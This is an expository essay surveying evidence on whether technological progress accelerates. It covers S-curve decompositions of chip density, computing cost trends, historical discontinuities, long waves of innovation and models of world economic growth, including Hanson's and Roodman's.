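The most detailed decomposition of a technology into successive S-curves is for the transistor, the tiny switch used to build computer chips. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every one to two years. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, point out that some of this growth came from larger chips, since chip area doubled about every 8.3 years. To isolate the shrinking of the transistors, they counted transistors per square millimetre on the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, using Fairchild Semiconductor chips for the early years and Intel chips for the rest.

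They fitted three models and compared them using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, so lower is better. A model with two exponential periods, with a doubling time of 17 months until 1973 and 33 months afterwards, scored −26. Two S-curves scored −40, and six scored −46. The table lists the six S-curves, with their ceilings converted from logarithms and rounded.

| Wave | Midpoint | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling (transistors per mm²) | Multiple of previous ceiling |
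|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1966 | 6.1 | 18 | – |
| 2 | 1972 | 5.5 | 350 | 19 |
| 3 | 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 | 8 |
| 4 | 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 | 11 |
| 5 | 1999 | 4.9 | 680,000 | 22 |
| 6 | 2008 | 9.5 | about 9 million | 13 |

The last ceiling comes from the paper's confidence interval, because the printed central estimate is a thousand times higher than that interval and must be a misprint.

Burg and Ausubel describe density repeatedly rising about tenfold or more in some six years and then hardly changing for at least three. Transistors shrank quickly during only about two-thirds of the period. On average, the midpoints are 8.4 years apart and each ceiling is about 14 times the last. The formula for a stack then gives a doubling time of about 27 months, which falls between the two doubling times in the exponential model, as expected. The stack and Moore's Law describe the same growth, and the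 choice between them depends mainly on whether the pauses are real.

At least some of the pauses may not be real. The procedure for locating the waves looked for steep rises followed by four or more nearly flat years, and it deliberately favoured flat stretches, so it was likely to find them. The data also come from one company at a time, and a firm that brings out a new generation every few years will produce steps even if the industry as a whole advances smoothly. The evidence for more than one wave is fairly strong, since two S-curves scored much better than two exponentials, but it is weaker for exactly six, which improved the score by only a further 6 points.

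Burg and Ausubel also link the first wave to the flat, photographically printed transistor of 1959, the second to the metal-oxide transistor of 1964, the third to Intel's silicon gates around 1971 and the last to printing with deep ultraviolet light in the 1990s. They attach "perhaps" to several of these links, and one of the supposed causes, the 80486 processor of 1989, is a product, not a technique. The matches are weak evidence that these inventions caused the waves, because an industry with so many inventions will have one near any date.

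If the six waves are real, even an industry as successful as chipmaking went half a century without its breakthroughs coming faster or bringing larger gains. The gaps between the waves' midpoints are 6, 8, 11, 8 and 9 years, and the ceilings rise by factors of 19, 8, 11, 22 and 13, with no trend in either series.

The next wave is also hard to forecast. Burg and Ausubel thought that one was due, and suggested that demand for AI might create a market large enough to pay for it. They then fitted one larger S-curve through the inflection points of the six waves and inferred that density might level off after one or two more. They call this a speculative leap, and the estimate does rest on only six points. Intel stopped publishing the necessary figures in 2014, so outsiders cannot extend the series on the same basis. EEJournal reports that the Intel 4 manufacturing process fits twice as many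 transistors into a square millimetre as its predecessor, Intel 7. A doubling could be the start of a seventh wave, but it is far short of the tenfold rise of the earlier ones.

### Computing from gears to chips

Silicon chips are the latest of several technologies for calculating. People used mechanical calculators in the nineteenth century, then machines built from vacuum tubes, then from separate transistors, and finally from integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon. The economist William Nordhaus assembled the best-known series on the cost of computing in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He estimated that performance had improved on calculation by hand by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard of comparison, or about 41 to 46 doublings. The doublings came unevenly, and Nordhaus found a major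 break in the trend around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, asked whether such a long record is exponential. They used data that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had gathered on storing information, transmitting it and calculating with it. Each of these three functions has one series for raw performance and one for performance per dollar, and five of the six series reach back to the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues kept only record-setting data points, so each series follows the best technology available at the time.

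They fitted a curve that includes exponential growth as a special case:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the level and speed of growth, and λ sets its shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an exponential. When λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic, and the doubling time shrinks by about 0.69 × |λ| years each year. If λ were −0.1, for example, the doubling time would shrink by 25 days a year. A technology whose performance initially doubled every seven years would then reach a doubling time of zero, and infinite performance, after about a century.

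In all six series λ was negative and statistically significant. This is good evidence against a single exponential, partly because the model, unlike simpler tests, accounted for the tendency of neighbouring records to lie on the same side of the trend. It is much weaker evidence for hyperbolic growth. Nagy and colleagues also tried two exponentials joined at a break, and a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The broken exponential scored slightly better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored slightly worse in four. The researchers judged the differences too small to rank the three models, and the dates of the fitted singularities too uncertain to be meaningful.

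These curves nearly coincide over the past but imply different histories. A hyperbola means that progress has been speeding up all along, while a broken exponential means that it sped up once and then continued at a steady rate, as one would expect if electronics improved faster than gears. Kurzweil, who proposed the double exponential, builds a much larger argument on continuous acceleration, but the data fit a single speed-up about equally well.

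Nagy and colleagues offer one possible mechanism for the smooth version. Suppose an innovation needs many separate advances and is complete only when the last one arrives. The completion date is then the latest of many random dates, which usually follows one of three families of distributions, according to a theorem in statistics. If costs fall as the probability of completion rises, in a way that lets the costs of independent technologies be added together, the three families give hyperbolic, exponential and slower growth. The hyperbolic case, and so the singularity, arises only if every advance is certain to arrive by some fixed date, and nothing in the history of computing implies such a deadline.

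Computing accelerated over the long run, while the growth of chip density slowed from a doubling every 17 months to one every 33. These findings are compatible for two reasons. The chip series begins in 1959, after the change from mechanical to electronic machines, and that change may account for most of the long-run acceleration. Engineers also raised computing performance by running chips at higher speeds, not just by increasing their density.

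### How large the jumps are

Progress sometimes leaps when one technology succeeds another. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI progress might unfold, spent several years looking for such cases, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results. For each record-breaking event, the researchers extrapolated the earlier trend, as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years it would have taken to reach the new level. A jump of a hundred years means that one event brought a century of progress at the earlier rate. Grace called a jump robust if she judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend.

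Whether a technology counts as a leap or as part of an accelerating trend can depend heavily on how past progress is extrapolated. Weight for weight, explosives went from about half the power of TNT to twice its power over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. On those rounded figures, the jump equals some 5,600 years of exponential progress or three million years of linear progress. Both numbers are enormous, so the choice of trend hardly matters there, but it matters a great deal for the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was about 400 years ahead of its time. But warship size had followed something closer to a hyperbola, and against that trend the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

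The project covered 37 trends, or 38 by the count in Grace's summary. Ten events produced large robust jumps, each worth more than a century of progress. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a new class of superconductor. Five more events produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years, and another 48 departed from trends that were too unclear for the departure to mean much. About a third of the trends contained at least one large robust jump. These jumps accounted for about 14% of progress, averaged over the trends.

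Several of the ten involved a threshold. Aircraft could not compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. They had been getting faster in the meantime, so when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Missiles are a clearer case because they coast for most of their flight, so they can cross an ocean only if they are already moving at thousands of miles an hour. Aeroplanes still held the record when rockets first managed the distance in the 1950s, so the record had to jump, and the journey from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace notes that someone who had followed the progress of rockets could have predicted this.

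New physics explains other cases. Nuclear weapons release energy from inside the nucleus, which is far greater than the energy chemical explosives release from the bonds between atoms. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, work only when very cold, and theory seemed to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and the following year a related material did so at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero. Determination explains a few more cases. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous known record was about one mile. The German army sacrificed accuracy, payload and barrel life to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and perhaps nobody had wanted such a gun before.

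The Paris Gun fits a wider pattern: trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less certain ones, while all other trends averaged 0.7. Designers can usually raise one feature quickly by giving up others, whereas improving the overall usefulness of a product is harder. Even a real advance may be a large jump by one measure but no improvement by another. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a short message, it beat the fastest ships, which took over a week, but a ship would have been quicker for more than about 1,400 words.

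A technology's fame did not reliably predict a jump in progress. Penicillin produced no measurable jump in syphilis cases, deaths or the effectiveness of treatment, because an earlier drug already worked about as well for patients who could tolerate it. The study's two AI trends, chess performance and object recognition in photographs, also contained no substantial jumps. Even AlexNet was only a few years ahead of its trend, although that trend was very short.

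The dates give little reason to think that jumps are becoming more common. Most came after 1800, but better records since then could explain that. Their rate has not obviously increased since 1800, and seven of the nine robust jumps since 1900 happened by 1960. These numbers are small, and Grace warns that much of the underlying data is unreliable. They also count only jumps in particular measures, so they would not include a breakthrough that took effect gradually.

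### When a succession stays smooth

Leaps are uncommon partly because a new technology can overtake an old one without causing a leap. Suppose that two technologies each improve continuously and the record always belongs to the better one. When the newcomer overtakes, both are at the same level, so the record does not jump but starts to rise at the newcomer's faster rate. Foster's picture, in which the new technology starts below the old and overtakes it, therefore produces a record without jumps. The record jumps only if the new technology itself makes a leap, as nuclear weapons did, or if some other requirement keeps it out of the competition until it is already far ahead, as range did for aircraft.

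Corners, or sharp changes in the rate of progress, seem to be common. By Grace's quick count, 15 of 38 trends had at least one, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. For example, the intensity of the brightest artificial light grew by about 0.5% a year until the 1940s and by an average of 90% a year over the next 65 years, mostly because of lasers. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, though she cautions that the relationship needs checking.

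But a faster rate may not last. The height of the tallest structure took seven thousand years to go from 5 metres to 13, and then five successive Egyptian pyramids raised it to 146.5 metres in about a century. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. It never filled its holds, lost money for years and ended up laying telegraph cable. In both cases, as with airspeed, the record had gone well beyond what most people had a use for.

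Chip buyers, by contrast, wanted denser chips for their own sake. Each generation opened new markets, and the sales helped pay for the next round of research. Burg and Ausubel think the pauses between waves served an economic purpose, because manufacturers could earn back their investment by selling products based on established methods. A succession of technologies is most likely to stay smooth when people will pay for each improvement and the next technology is already competing before the old one levels off.

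Grace's data give little support to the idea that a measure which depends on many parts should be smoother than one which depends on few. She finds the idea intuitive, since jumps in the parts would average out, but the eight trends closest to basic physics were not especially jumpy.

### Which successions get plotted

People who want to show that a new S-curve always begins usually point to computing, which is a fair example but not a random one. If a hundred technologies each had a one-in-two chance of getting a better successor in time whenever they neared their ceiling, about six would have an unbroken record after four such handovers. Someone who plotted only those six would see a successor arrive 24 times out of 24, but the chance of a fifth handover would still be one in two.

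The same filter can affect a single chart. Nagy and colleagues followed the best technology at each date, which is the right way to measure the frontier but leaves out every approach that failed to reach it. They also measured broad functions, such as calculations per second, which could keep improving when a completely different machine took over. A chart of the speed of mechanical calculators alone would have levelled off long ago.

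Broader surveys reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested simple forecasting rules on the costs of 62 technologies and concluded that progress is forecastable, with errors that grow predictably the further ahead one looks. But a technology can enter such a database only if someone recorded its cost and production for years, and people seldom do that for products that failed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* agrees that exponential trends are "surprisingly common". It also quotes popular authors who go much further, including some who expect nearly all of medicine to improve exponentially because they think it has become an information technology. They assume that any field that uses computers will improve the way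 the most successful field has.

The AI Impacts study has the opposite bias. AI Impacts had offered rewards for examples of sudden progress, and Grace acknowledges that the group selected trends for being discontinuous. A third of those trends contained a large jump, and she therefore treats that share as an upper limit for technology in general. Neither her collection nor the famous charts can show how often an ordinary succession of technologies continues, stops or jumps.

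An unbroken record is still some evidence that another successor will come if fields differ in how likely they are to produce one. Suppose that half of the hundred technologies have a 90% chance of finding a successor each time and the other half have only a 10% chance. About 33 would survive four handovers, nearly all of them from the first group, and their chance of a fifth would be about 90%. A single survivor's chart would look the same as in the earlier case, where the chance was one in two. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know how many successions failed, which requires a sample of technologies that weren't chosen for their results. Grace lists a more random sample among the questions her project left open.

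## Technological paradigms and long waves of innovation

Some economists list the major innovations of the past two centuries, from every industry, and test whether the innovations arrived in clusters or at a rising rate. To do this, they must distinguish major innovations from ordinary improvements, and the most influential way of doing so comes from the history of science.

### From science to engineering

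In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a shared paradigm. A paradigm is a set of theories, methods and model solutions, and it determines which puzzles are worth solving. If enough anomalies (results that don't fit the paradigm) accumulate, scientists lose confidence in it and adopt a new one.

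The economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea of a paradigm to engineering in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). He defined a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving selected problems using selected scientific principles and materials. Progress within a paradigm follows a trajectory, as when chipmakers spent decades making silicon transistors smaller and cheaper. A paradigm also draws engineers' attention away from alternatives, so they may be slow to see what could replace it.

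Dosi thought that science, firms and public institutions together select a paradigm, and that buyers then influence the direction of progress within it. He was criticising two simpler theories. In the demand-pull theory, inventors supply what buyers want. But people wanted faster calculation for centuries, so demand cannot explain why electronics arrived when it did. In the technology-push theory, science advances and products follow, which leaves out the economic judgement about which possibilities to fund.

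Like Ayres's life cycle, Dosi's account implies that progress within a paradigm eventually slows, but it does not predict how long a paradigm will last or how soon the next will follow. The comparison with science is also loose, because a scientific theory in crisis fails to explain observations, whereas an ageing technology usually still works and may keep selling for decades.

### Abandoning a technology that still works

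Edward Constant, a historian of technology, proposed in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980) that engineers may give up a machine that has not failed because of a "presumptive anomaly". This arises when science predicts that a working technology will fail under future conditions, or that a very different one would do much better.

Propeller aircraft were improving quickly in the late 1920s. But aerodynamic theory implied that a well-streamlined aeroplane could fly at close to the speed of sound, and that propellers would lose much of their efficiency at such speeds. It also suggested that engineers could make compressors and turbines far more efficient by treating their blades as small wings. Frank Whittle, a young British air force officer, patented a turbojet in 1930 and ran one on a test bench in 1937. In Germany, Hans von Ohain's engine powered the first jet flight in August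 1939. A propeller aircraft had broken the world speed record only months earlier, so the record alone gave no warning of the loss of efficiency that theory had predicted.

A presumptive anomaly therefore provides outside evidence that a fitted curve cannot, but it is useful only if the predicted limit is real. The propeller's limit came from well-understood physics, but in Christensen's study of disk drives, the expected limit of the older heads kept receding as some firms improved them. Even a correct prediction does not establish when the replacement will arrive. Jet fighters entered service in 1944, fourteen years after Whittle's patent, and they might have taken longer without a war.

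### Measuring the overlap

Old and new technologies usually coexist for years. John Fisher and Robert Pry, who worked at General Electric, proposed in 1971 to track the overlap through market shares. Their model applies when a new product does the same job as an old one. Coccia (2020), in *Cyclical phenomena in technological change*, gives synthetic and natural rubber as an example, and steamships and sailing ships as another. If f is the new technology's share of the market, then

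f / (1 − f) = e^((t − M)/W)

Here t is the date, M is the date on which the two technologies have equal shares, and W is the width of the curve. (Fisher and Pry wrote 2α instead of 1/W.) The left side is the ratio of the new technology's share to the old one's. It grows by a constant percentage each year, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The new technology's share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, so the forecaster does not have to estimate the ceiling.

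One of Fisher and Pry's cases was American steel, where the open-hearth furnace replaced the Bessemer process. They put the midpoint at 1907 and the climb from 10% to 90% of the market at about 42 years, so W is about 9.6 years. On that curve, the open-hearth share is 14% in 1890 and 32% in 1900. A forecaster in 1900 with those two figures would have calculated that the ratio of open-hearth to Bessemer steel had risen from 0.17 to 0.48, a factor of about 2.8 in ten years. The ratio had to rise by a further factor of 2.1 to reach 1, which would take seven years at the same rate and give the correct midpoint of 1907.

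The forecast would have gone wrong later because the model assumes that a substitution, once begun, will run to completion. The basic oxygen furnace, which blows pure oxygen through the iron, displaced the open hearth in turn. Fisher and Pry estimated that this change took only about ten years, centred on 1968. Their other cases do not support the idea that substitutions are getting faster, though the two steel cases alone might suggest it. Detergent replaced soap in America in about nine years around 1951, while synthetic rubber was on course to take 58 years to replace natural rubber, with a midpoint in 1956.

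Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic extended the model in 1979 to several technologies at once. Each technology's share grows along a logistic curve, levels off, and later declines along another. Since the shares must add up to 100%, the technology that is levelling off gets whatever the others leave. If wood has 10% of the energy market and is declining, while oil has 30% and gas 10% and both are growing, coal must have the remaining 50%. As oil and gas grow, coal's share shrinks until it enters its own logistic decline, and oil, the older of the two growing fuels, then gets the remainder.

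The method described the history of world energy well but forecast badly. It predicted that coal would become a marginal fuel early in this century, yet coal still supplied about a quarter of the world's energy in the early 2020s. The equations could not account for a country like China, which industrialised on its own coal. Market shares also cannot show whether the technology as a whole is improving, since they always add up to 100%.

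Later researchers applied the model to transport and other infrastructure. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, reports their finding that such systems often took around 50 years to spread and that successive systems came about 50 years apart. Other technologies spread faster and at less regular intervals. Nobody has explained why infrastructure follows this interval, but it matches the length of the cycles that some economists had already claimed to find in the economy as a whole.

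### Fifty-year waves

The Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff argued in the 1920s that prices and output rise and fall in waves of about half a century. In *Business Cycles* (1939), Joseph Schumpeter attributed the waves to innovation. An entrepreneur succeeds with something radically new, many others imitate it, and the resulting investment lifts the economy until the opportunities run out. Schumpeter dated one wave from 1787 to 1842, during the Industrial Revolution, and a second, built on railways, from 1843 to 1897. A third began in 1898 and started to decline in 1925.

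Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, reviewed Schumpeter's book and raised doubts that shaped later research. *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* (Kleinknecht, 1987) summarises his objections that Schumpeter had not shown that the waves appeared in anything except prices, that radical innovations came in clusters, or that there was any reason for them to do so.

Christopher Freeman and Carlota Perez answered the last of these doubts by looking at groups of related technologies together with the institutions they need. Perez's version, in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), has five surges, each beginning with an event that showed investors what the new technologies could do.

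| Surge | Opening event | Year | Years since the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-powered industry | Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford | 1771 | – |
| Steam and railways | Trial of the *Rocket* locomotive | 1829 | 58 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Carnegie's Bessemer steelworks near Pittsburgh | 1875 | 46 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | Ford's Model T | 1908 | 33 |
| Computing and telecommunications | Intel's first microprocessor | 1971 | 63 |

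Each surge has four phases. In the irruption phase, the new industries grow quickly within an economy still organised around the old ones. In the frenzy phase, investors fund more capacity than anyone can yet use and inflate a bubble. A crash usually follows, along with a turning point when governments and firms change their rules and habits to suit the new technology. The synergy phase then brings broad growth. In the maturity phase, markets fill up, returns fall, and investors begin to look for something else.

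Perez's dates do not support the claim that breakthroughs arrive ever faster. The first three gaps do shrink, by about a quarter each time, and extrapolating from them in 1908 would have put the next surge in the early 1930s, but it came almost forty years later. However, four gaps are too few to establish any pattern, and the dates are open to dispute. Freeman and Francisco Louçã date each wave from when its technologies had spread widely enough to lift the economy, so they start the railway wave in 1848 and the mass-production wave in 1941.

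Long waves are easy to find in almost any history. The encyclopaedia entry *Long Waves* cites one count of nineteen since the year 930, and other work that traces them back five thousand years. *When is a Wave a Wave?* (Silverberg, 2005) gives a statistical reason. Many economic series fluctuate on every timescale, and the slowest fluctuations are the largest. The strongest cycle an analyst finds in such a series will last about half as long as the record. Twentieth-century economists had 100 to 150 years of statistics and found cycles of 50 to 60 years.

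### Do innovations cluster?

In 1975 the German economist Gerhard Mensch tried to supply the missing evidence on bunching. He listed what he called basic innovations, those that create new industries, and concluded that they cluster in the depths of depressions such as those of the 1880s and 1930s. He argued that firms have little reason to take risks while existing products sell well, and try something radical only when profits collapse. In support, he noted that inventions were spread more randomly over time than innovations (the first practical uses of inventions), as one would expect if firms left inventions unused until profits collapsed.

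John Clark, Freeman and Luc Soete disputed both his data and his timing. They thought that basic innovations came throughout the wave, though mostly at the start of the recovery. They also held that when an innovation spreads matters more than when it first appears. Later work by Silverberg and Doris Lehnert supports this second point. Silverberg reports that they found almost no correlation between innovation and productivity growth in the same period, but that innovation predicted productivity growth 20 to 30 years later.

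Bunches prove little by themselves, because random events also bunch. The standard model of independent random events is the Poisson process. If events arrive at an average rate of μ a year, and one event makes another neither more nor less likely, the probability of exactly j events in a year is

e^(−μ) × μ^j / j!

where j! means 1 × 2 × … × j. With an average of one innovation a year, about 37% of years have none, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more. Over two centuries there would be about 74 empty years and about four years with four innovations or more. A historian could easily take those four for a sign of something special about their times.

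In a Poisson process, the variance of the yearly counts (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean, so comparing the two provides a test for clustering. A larger variance, called overdispersion, can mean that events are more clustered than chance would produce, but it can also result from a rising rate, which puts many events in late years and few in early ones. The analyst therefore has to allow for the trend before testing for clusters.

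In *Breaking the waves* (2003), Silverberg and Bart Verspagen tested whether innovations cluster in time. They compared a Poisson regression, in which the expected number of innovations changes smoothly over time, with a negative binomial model, in which the rate also varies at random around its trend. The negative binomial model fitted significantly better, which indicated that innovations clustered even after allowing for the trend. But they found no evidence of a regular cycle, or that a burst of innovation made further innovation more likely in the years that followed. The clusters appeared to be random. They concluded that writers who explained long waves by clusters of basic innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

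### A slowly rising rate

The trend matters more for the question of acceleration. Silverberg and Lehnert found in 1993 that the arrival rate of basic innovations rose by between 0.5% and 1% a year, depending on the list, and that the rise was highly significant. At those rates, the frequency doubles every 70 to 140 years. De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, obtained a similar figure from Silverberg and Verspagen's list, which runs from 1764 to 1976. If the cycles in their model are excluded, their estimates imply about one basic innovation every three years in 1764 and nearly three a year in 1976.

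This is evidence that breakthroughs have become more frequent, at least across the whole economy. But the increase is far too slow to fit a model in which the gaps between breakthroughs keep halving, and steady growth of 1% a year does not lead to a singularity. Silverberg and Verspagen found that the trend was more complicated than steady exponential growth, so it is risky to extrapolate it beyond 1976.

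Much of the rise may reflect population growth. The world's population grew about fivefold between 1764 and 1976, or 0.8% a year. The number of basic innovations per person therefore fell by almost half if the low end of Silverberg and Lehnert's range is right, or rose by more than half if the high end is. Better records of recent times could also account for some of the trend. The lists also count every innovation equally, so they don't show whether breakthroughs became larger.

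### Whose list?

Mensch took his cases largely from a 1958 book by John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman. Clark, Freeman and Soete objected that the book dealt more with inventions than with innovations, and that its cases were never meant to be a representative sample. Other researchers then compiled their own lists. Kleinknecht compared Mensch's list with one by Jaap van Duijn and another by Heinz-Dieter Haustein and Erich Neuwirth, which held between 133 and 170 innovations each. The only two lists drawn up independently, van Duijn's and Haustein and Neuwirth's, overlapped only modestly.

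Even when the compilers agreed to include an innovation, they often dated it differently. One might date the steamship from its first commercial success and another from its first Atlantic crossing. Most of these dates differed by only a few years, too little to move an innovation from one fifty-year wave to another but enough to create or erase a narrow cluster.

Kleinknecht added the three lists together and counted an innovation once for each list that named it, because he took agreement among experts as a sign of importance. He found little evidence of waves before the middle of the nineteenth century and two clear ones afterwards, about 12 years ahead of the economic upswings of 1893–1913 and 1939–1974. But his counting method can create clusters, because an innovation that appears on all three lists under the same year adds three to that year's total. Silverberg and Verspagen combined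 van Duijn's list with Haustein and Neuwirth's, counted each innovation once and used the earliest date.

The results depended as much on the choice of periods as on the choice of innovations. Solomos Solomou, a critic of long waves, divided van Duijn's data by Mensch's narrow clusters and found an almost perfectly random pattern. Kleinknecht divided the data into broader periods based on his own dating of the economic waves and found significant differences. Silverberg objects that this procedure may pick out random spells of high and low activity, and that the test Kleinknecht used does not suit counts of rare events.

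Analysts can disagree even about a single list. De Groot and Franses used Silverberg and Verspagen's data and reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. They tried every length from 1 to 66 years and kept the five that fitted best, a procedure that will find some cycles even in random data. Even so, two of the five were not statistically significant. The combined cycle also has no stable relation to the long wave. Innovation was low during economic lows before about 1850 but high during those after about 1880.

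The evidence for a rising rate of innovation is stronger than the evidence for long waves, because Silverberg and Lehnert found the rise in every series they tested. The size of the rise is less certain. Over two centuries, growth of 0.5% a year multiplies the rate by 2.7, while growth of 1% multiplies it by 7.4. The lists of innovations may also share a bias, since they all rely on expert opinion and the later compilers knew Mensch's list. A list of AI breakthroughs could be tested the same way, but it would be much shorter and depend just as much on its compiler's judgment.

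The distinction between basic innovations and improvements may be artificial. Silverberg and Verspagen built a model in which inventors explore a grid of possible technologies, and a technology becomes usable only when a chain of others connects it to what already exists. Most discoveries extend a chain by one step, but occasionally one closes a gap and makes many technologies usable at once. The model produces innovations of every size, with no natural boundary between major and minor ones. Clustering appears stronger when analysts count only the largest innovations, so analysts who agree on the facts but use different size cutoffs could disagree about whether breakthroughs come in waves.

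## World economic growth as a series of regimes

The lists of basic innovations depend on what their compilers chose to count. Another way to look for acceleration is to track the total output of the world economy, which took millennia to double in prehistory and now doubles in about twenty years. Economists have described this history either as a few growth regimes, each with a roughly constant percentage rate, separated by rare transitions such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, or as a single accelerating process in which those revolutions are fluctuations.

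### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world output as a sum of exponentials, one for each "mode" of growth:

y(t) = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Here y is output, t is time, each D is a mode's doubling time, and each c sets that mode's initial size. Every mode exists from the beginning, but a fast-growing one starts too small to affect the total. Its share of output then rises along a logistic curve, as in Fisher and Pry's model of substitution.

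Hanson fitted this formula to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC, most of them from the economic historian Brad DeLong. He needed four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year term had no obvious meaning. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum made the industrial transition too quick. He therefore tried a formula that lets each transition be as sharp or as gradual as the data require:

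C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new modes. If a is 1, the formula is their sum. If a is large, growth switches suddenly to the faster mode, and if a is close to zero, the change is very gradual. Three modes were enough with this formula.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed relative to previous mode | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | – |
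| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times | 0.094 |

For hunting, the previous "mode" is the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

The parameter a determines how abrupt each transition is, because the new mode's weight in the overall growth rate takes 6.3/a of its own doublings to rise from 10% to 90%. For farming that is under three doublings, or about 2,400 years. For industry it is 67 doublings, or about 430 years, from the early 1800s to the 2230s. The industrial transition is thus faster in calendar time but far more gradual when measured in doublings. Hanson's interpretation is that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas industry and farming improved each other.

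If the next mode outpaced industry by one of the three factors in the table, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date of the transition is less clear, because it depends on the rule used to estimate it. Hunting and farming each multiplied output by a few hundred, and industry has already exceeded that, so assuming the same factor for industry puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Using the number of times a mode doubles while it dominates gives 2067 or 2075 instead. Hanson makes these estimates conditional on a faster mode being possible, and in the abstract of the December 2000 version he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

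### A single accelerating process

Michael Kremer's 1993 model starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A larger population contains more inventors, and each invention can raise everyone's output. For most of history, extra output supported more people instead of making people richer, and those people had further ideas. In the simplest case, technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to population, and population grows in step with technology, so population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its own size.

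Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the general form of this process as

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

where y is population or output, s sets the pace, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by y gives a percentage growth rate of s × y^B. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, the growth rate rises as y does.

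To see why this leads to infinity at a finite date, consider the quantity y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. The equation implies that it falls by the same amount, sB, every year. It must therefore reach zero on some definite date t_c, and when it does, y is infinite:

y = (sB(t_c − t))^(−1/B)

This is a hyperbola, in which each doubling takes 1/2^B times as long as the one before. With B = 1, the doubling time halves each time. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population and, apparently in jest, predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation where Roodman worked, has pointed out that population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

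Kremer tested the equation on population estimates reaching back a million years and put B at 1.22. Roodman thought Kremer's statistics treated chance too simply, because a plague or a lucky invention that changes output in one decade also affects growth in every later decade. His version adds a constant term for depreciation and a random shock at every instant, so it produces a range of possible histories, including some where people invent the wheel a thousand years earlier or never invent it.

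Using output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling should take about 68% as long as the one before. The median date of the explosion is 2047 and, assuming the equation holds, the probability that it never happens is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman notes that infinite output would violate the laws of physics, and suggests reading the result as a sign of instability. Growth might rise greatly, or the economy might collapse if it destroyed a resource it needs.

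He also reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model predicted for them. The fit is close, but the model may overstate the role of chance, since only about a fifth of observations should fall in that range.

### How much the early data can bear

Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) found very little evidence that growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to derive from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The output series have the same weakness, because DeLong calculated early output from population estimates. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in DeLong's data rise roughly in line with the size of the economy, but this finding is therefore not independent confirmation of early acceleration.

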